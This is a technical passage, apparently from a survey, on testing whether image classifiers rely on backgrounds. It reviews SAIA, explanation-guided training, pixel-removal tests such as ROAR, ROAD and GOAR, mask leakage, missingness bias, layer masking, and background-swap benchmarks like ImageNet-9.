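Hypotheses can also come from sources other than maps. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) developed SAIA, a program in which a language model proposes cues and tests them on images. To evaluate it, they built 130 models with 18 types of known dependency. Each model detects one kind of object but gives it a lower score if a certain attribute is missing. About a quarter of the models depend on the object's surroundings, such as a kitchen, a city or a beach. Others depend on the object's colour or material, or on the age or gender of a person using it.

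Each model combines two existing networks, one that scores the object and one that checks for the attribute. If the attribute is missing, the model reduces the score by an adjustable amount. With a reduction of 90%, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 in a city. The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher value of this setting, α, means a larger reduction, but in its results 0.9 means strong reliance and 0.5 means weaker reliance.

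SAIA first looks at photographs that receive high scores and lists possible reasons. It then generates new images or edits existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and records how the scores change. Once it reaches a conclusion, it creates twenty images of the object, ten with the suspected attribute, which should score high, and ten without it, which should score low. If the average scores of the two groups are too similar, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts another round. In one case, it first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. It then found that images of children interacting with the bears scored highest, so it changed its hypothesis. Most searches ended after two to four rounds.

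Li and colleagues also measured how well the final description predicted whether a model would score a new image high or low. Accuracy generally improved from round to round and was higher than that of similar programs that didn't check their own conclusions. SAIA's advantage was smaller when a language model judged which description was closer to the true dependency. Even for strongly reliant models, the judge preferred SAIA's descriptions only 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

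SAIA had more trouble with models that depended on two attributes. It found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. One model in the second group responded fully to benches that were wooden or on a beach. As with the interchangeable bird parts in FunnyBirds, removing the beach from a picture of a wooden bench doesn't change the score, so a simple experiment can miss a background cue that the model uses.

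The search also produced plausible findings for models in actual use. According to SAIA, the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and the image model CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. Li and colleagues checked this with real photographs. Pedestrians scored 0.49 on average with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. Teachers scored 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one, less than half the difference found in generated images. The real photographs also differ in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than edits to a single photograph.

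The benchmark measures missed cues, but it can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a dependency to find. It also doesn't include saliency maps as a comparison. A rule creates each dependency by lowering the model's score whenever the attribute is missing, and a network that has learned from data to use a background may respond less predictably. The results support searching by experiment, but they don't show how often SAIA would wrongly report that an ordinary classifier relies on backgrounds.

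### Training networks to produce object-centred maps

If a saliency map highlights the background, a developer may try to correct the network by training it to produce maps that highlight the object. This approach is one form of explanation-guided learning. It adds a second term to the training objective:

L = L(classification) + λ × L(guidance),

where λ determines how much the guidance counts. The network could satisfy the second term by ceasing to use the background, or it could learn to produce better-looking maps while still using it.

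Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by pasting small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They planted three types of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a kind of background photograph that tended to go with each class, and a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a random shortcut would match in 10%. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on 20,000 images for each setting, then tested them on images with the same correlation and on images with random shortcuts.

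Two of their training objectives constrain the saliency map, here a gradient map. *Invariance* penalises scores outside the object, and *Alignment* rewards similarity to the object's mask. Two others change the training images. *Sufficiency* trains the network to classify the object on a plain background. *Uncertainty* covers the object with a circle and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

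To measure how well the maps agreed with the mask, Dembinsky and colleagues calculated the share of the total importance that lay on the object:

importance mass = (sum of absolute scores on the object) / (sum of absolute scores in the whole image).

Constraining the maps raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Changing the training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. For each setting, λ was chosen to maximise accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, so the 1.6-point gain is, if anything, too high an estimate.

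The maps improved mainly for the gradient and related methods. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the image and measure how the output changes, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. If the networks had simply stopped using the backgrounds, one would expect these methods to show this change too.

Model C from the water bird example, with its score of f + 2b, shows how a gradient map can improve without any change in behaviour. Its gradient is 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, so only a third of the importance lies on the bird. We can replace 2b with a function that equals 2 for all b near 1 (water) and −2 for all b near −1 (land). The new model gives every photograph the same score as before, but the function is flat around both values, so the background's gradient is zero and all the importance lies on the bird. A penalty on background gradients would be zero for the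 new model, although it relies on the background just as much. Dembinsky and colleagues don't establish that their networks did this, but they interpret the results as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

To measure what the networks used, they calculated the foreground preference:

Φ = A(foreground) − A(shortcut),

where A(foreground) is accuracy on images that show only the object, and A(shortcut) is accuracy on images that show only the shortcut, with the class it indicates counted as correct. A network with 70% accuracy on objects alone and 40% on shortcuts alone has a preference of +30 points. With 50% and 90%, it would be −40. The preference can also rise when a network gets worse at using the shortcut without getting better at recognising the object, so Dembinsky and colleagues report both accuracies as well.

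Without guidance, the ResNet-18 relied more on the corner square than on the object at every correlation. With background photographs, it relied more on the object at the lowest correlation but tended to rely more on the background at 95%. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the model towards using the object, especially for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. It was less effective against the colour cast, because isolating the object doesn't remove a tint that also covers it.

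Two details complicate these measurements. Sufficiency trains networks on isolated objects, so part of its gain in A(foreground) may come from familiarity with such images. That familiarity can't explain its better accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts. The plain area that replaces the object in background-only images may also reveal the object's outline, although Dembinsky and colleagues say the fill prevents its shape from leaking. A network that recognised a shoe by this outline would appear to be using the background.

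Better behaviour didn't guarantee more faithful maps either. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy with random shortcuts and foreground preference, but all six explanation methods did worse on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness. A developer who judged the training by its maps could therefore reject a change that had helped.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, constrained a different kind of map. Their method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the network's answer when shown alone and lowers its confidence when removed. Training penalises the contribution of the most important region if it lies outside the object, and applies a separate penalty to less important regions outside the object. This constraint should be harder to satisfy with a flat gradient, because the map depends on the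 network's output when parts of the image are missing.

On Saliency-Bench, a set of everyday photographs with object masks, this training raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 41.2% to 55.9% and the share of images in which the map pointed to the object from 45.3% to 56.0%. But much of the benefit may have come from the masks themselves. When Chen and colleagues used the same masks only to change backgrounds during training, accuracy was 56.3% with backgrounds removed and 55.9% with backgrounds swapped. Across six combinations of network and dataset, their method had the highest average accuracy, at 68.6% compared with 67.6% and 67.4% for the other two, but it was the best of the three in only half of the combinations.

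They measured these accuracies on the original photographs, where the usual relation between objects and backgrounds presumably still holds. A network can therefore improve on this test while still using the background. Chen and colleagues caution that better localisation "does not by itself demonstrate reduced causal reliance on background content".

The reverse also occurred in a small experiment with a program that operates a phone by tapping the screen. Training it with rewards for correct taps, without constraining its maps, raised its success rate from 84.6% to 87.7%, but the share of maps that pointed to the correct button fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. The experiment used only one training run per method, so the differences could be due to chance.

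## Pixel-removal tests and what the mask's shape reveals

Experimenters can only plant cues in datasets that they build or alter. For ordinary photographs, the most popular way to test a saliency map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. If the map is faithful, removing these pixels should lower the output more than removing others. But an image can't have empty pixels, so the removed ones have to be replaced with something. Both the replacement and the outline of the removed area can affect the result.

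### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability of the original label after each step. A good map produces a curve that drops quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a curve that rises quickly. The average height of the curve summarises either test in one number.

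For example, suppose a classifier gives the label "water bird" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph with four regions. Map A and map B rank the regions in opposite orders.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Map A does better because its deletion curve is lower. Map A's insertion curve is map B's row read from right to left (0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9). Inserting the most important pixels first is therefore the same experiment as deleting the least important ones first, as long as both tests use the same filling. Researchers often run a deletion test in both orders, and a faithful map should do well in both.

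However, the classifier was trained only on complete photographs. If its output falls when pixels are removed, the map may have found the important pixels, or the classifier may be reacting to the grey holes. The pixel-removal test that Binder and colleagues ran has this ambiguity.

### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2019 called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It gives the network a chance to get used to the holes:

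1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Choose a percentage, such as 10%, and replace that share of each image's pixels with a fixed colour, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat the process with other percentages.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. The network has now been trained on images with holes, so the holes alone should no longer lower its accuracy.

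Retraining takes a lot of compute, because every saliency method needs a new network for every percentage of pixels removed. It also means testing a surrogate instead of the original network, and Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that conclusions about the surrogate may not hold for the original.

In the water bird example, model C gives the background twice as much weight as the bird and labels 90 of the 100 photographs correctly. A faithful map of model C therefore ranks the background first. When experimenters remove the background and retrain, the new network learns to use the bird and gets all 100 right. If they instead use a map that wrongly ranks the bird first, they remove the bird, and the new network has to use the background and gets 90 right. ROAR gives the better score to the map that leads to lower accuracy, which here is the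 wrong map. The test has measured which pixels carry more information about the label in the dataset, not which ones model C relied on.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) write in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundant features could make the test misleading, but did not observe this in practice. Backgrounds seem a likely place for it to happen, since a background that predicts the label is almost by definition redundant with the object.

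### How a hole can give away the label

Another side effect of retraining is that the new network can learn to recognise the class from the shape and position of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used information theory to analyse this mask leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the class, which is 1 bit for two equally likely classes. The mutual information I(C;x′) = H(C) − H(C|x′) is the average amount by which seeing the altered image reduces this uncertainty. The conditional mutual information I(C;x′|M) is the average reduction for someone who already knows the mask.

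Mutual information limits how accurate a retrained network can be. With two equally likely classes, the best possible accuracy is 50% at 0 bits and 100% at 1 bit. At half a bit, it is between 75% and 89%.

The identity follows from adding up the information in the image and the mask together in two ways. Someone who looks at the mask first and the image second learns I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M). Someone who looks at them in the opposite order learns I(C;x′) + I(C;M|x′). The totals must be equal, so

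I(C;x′) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

Rong and colleagues give each term a name:

- **Evaluation outcome, I(C;x′):** everything the altered image reveals about the class. This determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach.
- **Feature information, I(C;x′|M):** what the altered image adds once the mask is known. This is what the test should measure.
- **Mask information, I(C;M):** what the mask alone reveals about the class.
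- **Mitigator, I(C;M|x′):** what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

If the fill colour occurs nowhere else in the image, anyone can read the mask directly from the altered image. The mask then adds no information beyond that image, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the outcome.

### A one-bit example

Suppose there are two equally likely classes. An object appears on the left of the image in one class and on the right in the other, and the rest of the image is random noise. A saliency map correctly marks the object, and the experimenters cover the object with a grey patch. The map has identified all the informative pixels, since the remaining ones contain no information about the class. But a retrained network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the patch.

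If the experimenters fill the gap with the same kind of noise as the rest of the image, nobody can tell where the object was.

| | Grey patch | Matching noise |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mask information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mitigator | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Evaluation outcome | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The mask information is 1 bit in both cases because the mask hasn't changed. With matching noise, the altered image reveals nothing, so seeing the mask afterwards would still provide the full bit, which means the mitigator cancels the mask information.

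With the grey patch, ROAR would give a perfect map the worst possible score. Leakage has the opposite effect if the experimenters remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, because higher accuracy then counts as success. Rong and colleagues describe a useless map whose lowest-ranked pixels are at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network could identify the class from the position of the holes, and the map would get the best possible score. Leakage can therefore cause the two removal orders to rank methods differently.

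Class information leaked by the mask's shape can also make a saliency method look worse than random. A random mask is unrelated to the class, so it leaks nothing, while a map that follows the object's shape may leak a lot. This may partly explain why Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than random in the retraining experiment that Sixt and colleagues cited.

### How much masks leak, and how ROAD hides them

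To measure the leakage, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and eight saliency methods based on Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the black-and-white masks. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 85% for a network trained on the complete photographs.

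They also trained a small network to tell removed pixels from original ones. The network made almost no mistakes when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour. The mitigator must therefore have been close to zero, and the retrained networks had access to most of what the masks revealed.

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

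The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the highest-ranked pixels, according to the same SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients.

| Filling and network | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour, original network | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| Fixed colour, retrained | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Noisy linear, original network | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |
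| Noisy linear, retrained | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |

When removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, the original network's accuracy collapses almost at once, while the retrained network is as accurate with half the pixels missing as with a tenth missing. With the new filling, the two networks' accuracies are much closer when few pixels are missing, but still far apart when 90% are. The retrained network's accuracy of 60.4% could come from genuine information in the blurry interpolated image, but some leakage may also remain, because the small detection network could still identify some of the removed pixels.

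Rong and colleagues then ranked the eight saliency methods using each version of the test and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They repeated this on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of 101 kinds of food. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
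| Highest first and lowest first, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Highest first and lowest first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and original networks, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and original networks, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Retraining no longer made much difference to the rankings, so they recommend skipping it. The resulting test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), uses noisy linear imputation and the original network. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also tests the network people want to understand, which may be the greater advantage.

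The evidence that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree is weaker. ROAD doesn't retrain the model, and without retraining, agreement on Food-101 fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' curves were often so close together that small differences changed the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Even on CIFAR-10, agreement shows only that the rankings are consistent, which could be because both versions of the test share a bias.

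### Blurring a map improves its score

Song and colleagues found such a bias. They start from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. Blurring a saliency map without using the image, the label or the network therefore can't add information about the network. If blurring still improves the score, a better score doesn't prove that a map is more informative.

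They prove that this can happen with an image of two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 at random. The class equals the first pixel. The map ranks the first pixel highest for a random half of the images and the second pixel highest for the rest, and this ranking reflects what the model or the saliency method treats as important. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixel with 0. The class is still visible whenever the second pixel was removed, and the best possible accuracy is 75%. If a processing step changes every map so that the first pixel always ranks highest, ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the class, and accuracy falls to 50%. The score has improved, although the processed map is the same for every model and contains no information about any of them.

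Song and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers and of 200 bird species. They either blurred the maps with a Gaussian filter or applied max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby. For each filter, they made 81 comparisons with the unprocessed maps.

| Test | Score improved by blurring | Score improved by max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
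| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These figures reflect only the direction of the change, and some differences were small. Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are so coarse that blurring hardly alters them. Among the unprocessed maps, smoothness was strongly related to the ROAR score, explaining 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

The inequality limits how much information a blurred map can contain, but not how usable that information is, so it doesn't prove that blurring makes a map worse. An encrypted map would contain as much information as the original, but its ranking of the pixels would be worthless. Blurring may lose information and still make the ranking more useful by averaging away noise.

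A comparison of two random masks is harder to explain in this way. One removed scattered pixels from the bird photographs, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. When half of each image was missing, retrained networks reached 71.0% with the scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle. At 90%, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither mask used any information about the network. A network can presumably infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole bird. Grad-CAM's smooth patches therefore have an advantage over a gradient method's speckled maps, whichever is more faithful. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, rather than abandoning the tests.

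### The choice of pixels as units

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, arguing that the result depends on the coordinates that describe the image. Suppose two images from different classes have pixel values (0, 0) and (1, 1). A network can tell them apart by either pixel, so the test has to remove both. If the same images were stored as the sum and difference of their two pixels, only the sums would differ, and removing one number would be enough.

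This matters less for a saliency map that people will read pixel by pixel, but Park and colleagues' other objection applies more directly. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map gives the pixels scores of 1, 2 and 0, which match the real differences, and another gives them 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy falls only once the first two pixels have both been removed, so both maps get the same result. Park and colleagues say that ROAD has both problems too.

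Their alternative, GOAR, shifts the whole image slightly in the direction opposite to the map's values instead of removing pixels completely. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, then makes the result look realistic again before a new network trains on it. This avoids sharp holes, but it again requires retraining, and the diffusion model may alter the evidence. Rong and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they filled gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask better than their own method did but added new patterns to a dog's body.

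Researchers still use ROAD despite these criticisms. Domeniconi and colleagues made it one of the three terms in their ARCC score in 2026. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new version of Integrated Gradients in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They used retraining, what they call "leakage-aware" tests, and tests that don't remove pixels. Using several kinds of test is sensible, especially because their method aims to produce less noisy maps. If those maps are also smoother, the bias that Song and colleagues describe could explain some of the improvement in a removal test.

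### When blank patches change the answer

Leakage is mainly a danger when a network has been trained on images with pixels removed. If a network has never seen such images, its prediction can change because of how the removed pixels are represented, not just because their content is lost. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs and compared a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer of similar size. For the ResNet, they blacked out the patches, since a convolutional network needs a complete grid and can't skip them. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, which also records the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so the researchers left out the tokens for the removed patches.

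The ResNet's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. For a photograph of a flatworm, it gave a wrong answer whether the missing patches were the most important, the least important or randomly chosen. Its answers included "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", while the transformer answered "flatworm" or "sea slug".

More generally, the ResNet soon changed its answers even when the least important patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was missing, its new answers had little to do with the photograph. The transformer usually kept its original answer, and when its answer changed, the new one tended to be a related class. The ResNet's mistakes are understandable because a chessboard of black squares resembles a crossword, but they don't show which parts of the flatworm it had been using.

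Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't fully remove the evidence, because Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise what a completely blurred photograph showed. Blacking out patches affected the transformer less than it affected the ResNet, but more than leaving out the tokens did.

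In another experiment, they removed people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the networks still detected the same other objects. The ResNet's predictions changed more than the transformer's. This is close to a test of reliance on context, but such tests are hard to interpret. The experiment can't tell us whether the ResNet had used the people as evidence that, for example, a tennis racket was present, or whether the black rectangles disturbed it.

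### The effect on LIME

Missingness bias affects saliency methods as well as the tests of them. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of an image, so the model predictions it uses come from images with missing parts.

Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps using eight different colours for the hidden patches. For the ResNet, when two maps of the same photograph used different colours, their highest-ranked patches agreed hardly more than those of two random maps. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were hidden by leaving out their tokens, which involves no colour.

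They then removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many answers changed. For each network, they ranked patches using its own LIME map, the map of a network with the same design but a different random starting point, the map of the other kind of network, and a random map. For the ResNet, answers changed about equally fast with all four maps. For the transformer, answers changed fastest with its own map and second fastest with the map of the other transformer, while removing patches ranked by the ResNet's map or the random map had little effect.

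The ResNet's result alone could mean either that its LIME maps were bad or that the removal test couldn't recognise good ones. Jain and colleagues therefore retrained both networks with a random half of the patches missing from each image. The retrained ResNet's own LIME map then clearly did better than the others, while the transformer's results hardly changed. LIME and its test had therefore been uninformative because of the holes left by removing patches, not because of a general property of convolutional networks.

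Unlike ROAR, whose masks come from the saliency maps and may reveal the class, this retraining uses random patches that are unrelated to the class. The network can therefore adapt to holes without learning to predict the label from them. However, the retrained network is still a surrogate for the original.

### Carrying the mask through the network

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tried to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to ignore a patch, without retraining. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network with the image, so that each layer has a record of which positions are missing.

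The hard part is the edge of a hole, where a filter covers both visible and missing pixels. If the method discarded these positions, the hole would grow at every layer until nothing remained. If it filled the missing pixels with zeros, the sudden change would look like an edge and set off the network's edge detectors. Layer masking therefore works as follows:

1. Before each convolution, fill a narrow strip just inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values. The strip only has to be as wide as the filter.
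2. Apply the convolution as usual.
3. Mark an output position as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input there, and as missing otherwise.
4. When the network finally averages over the whole grid, count only the visible positions.

A ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when a random half of the patches was missing. The table shows its average accuracy as the share of missing patches increased.

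| Filling | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Covering random parts of the image with black or grey patches caused more errors than covering the most important parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that randomly scattered patches look like a maze or crossword, while the most important patches tend to form one connected area. With layer masking, the reverse was true, as one would expect if the missing content were the main cause of the errors.

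Layer masking also improved LIME maps. Removing the 20 highest-ranked patches reduced accuracy to 33.4% when LIME had used layer masking, compared with 60.9% when it had used grey and 70.1% when it had used black. However, the experimenters removed these patches by covering them with grey, so this test has some missingness bias of its own. The maps also matched the objects' outlines better, but that is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

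### Masks that inform and masks that confuse

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether the shape of a hole in an image affects the network's prediction. They removed whole objects from photographs that the network had classified correctly, leaving holes with exactly the objects' outlines. They then cut each mask into four pieces, swapped the pieces between opposite corners and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask covers the same area with the same filling but no longer has a recognisable shape.

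The broken mask also leaves parts of the object visible, so accuracy should be higher with it. The size of this increase can be compared between fillings because they all remove the same content. If accuracy rises less with black than with layer masking, the network was probably getting some help from the shape of the blacked-out area. On average, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped mask and the highest with the broken one, so it seems to reveal the least about the shape.

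The results for individual classes show that a mask can push the answer in either direction.

A mask's shape or colour can help the network identify the object that was removed. A black, sunglasses-shaped hole on a face looks a lot like sunglasses, and a grey, obelisk-shaped hole looks like an obelisk. The network can therefore still give the right answer without the object, and a researcher might conclude that it recognises sunglasses from the face around them. The test then overestimates reliance on the background. The same risk exists when a blank rectangle of the object's size replaces the object, as in part of the ImageNet-9 background benchmark, or when removing an animal leaves a hole in the shape of its silhouette.

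A mask misleads the network if it looks like something from the wrong class. When the mask was filled with black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a colourful bee eater for a kite or a vulture. It might have recognised these birds' surroundings if the black shape had not misled it. In this case the test underestimates reliance on the background.

The two errors can cancel out. Suppose a network could identify 40 of 100 objects from the background alone. If the holes allow it to identify 15 more objects but cause it to get 15 of the original 40 wrong, it still identifies 40. A reasonable average therefore doesn't establish that the masks were harmless, so it helps to check each class separately.

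The errors also need different remedies, because training a network on images with holes makes the holes familiar, but their shape can still reveal the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included images with grey patches. Holes disrupted its predictions much less, and its average accuracy with grey or black fillings was at least as high as with layer masking. For large objects such as pizzas and crates, grey worked best when the broken mask left part of the object visible. But for sunglasses and megaliths, the results still suggested that the network was using the shape of the hole.

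Filling the hole with realistic content would hide its shape, but it can also restore the evidence that was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout is missing, where the most likely way to complete the picture is to draw another snout.

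## Experiments that swap or crop the background of photographs

Researchers can test whether an image model relies on backgrounds by changing the background of a photograph. This doesn't require a saliency map, so a mistaken map can't affect the result. But cutting out an object leaves a hole, and pasting it elsewhere leaves an edge, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the new background from the effect of the editing.

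### Training with and without objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained separate networks on objects and on backgrounds. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ImageNet photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. For the background set, they blacked out the boxes and left out training images whose boxes covered more than half of the picture. For the object set, they cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle containing all the boxes and blacked out any background that remained. They tested every network on every kind of image.

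| Trained on | Complete photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects only | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. The 14.4% in the last column measures how much information about the class the background contains, while the 3.8% measures how well an ordinary network classifies from the background when the object is missing. That network was not trained on images with black boxes, so the box itself may have caused some of its errors.

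The background signal also seems largely redundant. When Zhu and colleagues added the scores of the background network to those of the object network, accuracy rose only from 60.8% to 61.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks with people, after merging the labels into 127 broader classes. Given only the background, volunteers named the right class 18.4% of the time and the network 41.7%. Given only the object, volunteers were right 81.3% of the time and the network 75.3%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people and networks understand images differently. But the network had trained on 289,031 photographs with black boxes over the objects, and the volunteers presumably had no such practice. The network could also have learned which box shapes go with which classes, since a tall, narrow box is more likely to cover an obelisk than a crocodile.

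### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a larger set of tests called ImageNet-9. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and every image has exactly one marked object. They then edited the images in seven ways.

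| Name | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with pieces of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black hole with the object's outline | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
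| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T use the boxes that ImageNet's annotators drew. The other edited versions use GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates the object's outline. GrabCut makes mistakes, so Xiao and colleagues checked the test images by hand. They removed images with very poor outlines or a lot of leftover background. They also removed background images that still showed another object of the class. They did not check the training images by hand.

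To fill the box in Only-BG-T, the researchers took the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph outside the box, tiled the whole image with copies of it, and filled the box from the tiled image. They avoided inpainting with a neural network because the network might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect. The three mixed sets take their backgrounds from these tiled images.

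### Learning from backgrounds and being tested on them

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three background-only sets. Guessing among nine classes would give 11.1%.

| Trained on | Tested on the same kind of image | Tested on complete photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiled box (Only-BG-T) | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Black box (Only-BG-B) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Object-shaped hole (No-FG) | 70.9% | 48.9% |

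Most of these results fit the paper's summary of about 40–50%, but 54.3% is above that range and 70.9% is far above it. The network trained on photographs with object-shaped holes could learn from the shape of the hole as well as from the background. Cutting along an object's outline also leaves more background visible than cutting out a box, which may explain part of this network's lead. On complete photographs, which have no hole, its lead over the tiled version disappears.

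The last column is therefore the best evidence of background signal. A complete photograph has no hole that could reveal the class, yet networks trained on images with the objects removed still classified 42–49% of these photographs correctly. Some parts of objects probably remained in the unchecked training images, but they seem unlikely to account for most of this accuracy.

These figures don't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on backgrounds, so Xiao and colleagues also took networks trained on complete photographs and tested them on backgrounds alone. Networks trained on the full ImageNet collection classified 12–21% of the tiled images correctly. Networks trained on a larger version of the nine-class set, with about four times as many photographs, classified 42–46% correctly.

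The 11.1% chance rate may not apply to the ImageNet-trained networks, which choose among 1,000 labels. Many of those labels, such as "seashore", don't belong to any of the nine classes. If such answers count as errors, random guessing would be right only about 4% of the time, and 12–21% would be clearly better than chance.

### What the size of the box gives away

A box reveals the size, proportions and position of the object it replaced, and these can be clues to the class. Tiling doesn't hide them, because the copied strips don't line up with the rest of the photograph and leave visible seams and repetitions. The strip's width also depends on the box, so if the largest strip is the 70 pixels to the right of the box, the pattern inside the box repeats every 70 pixels.

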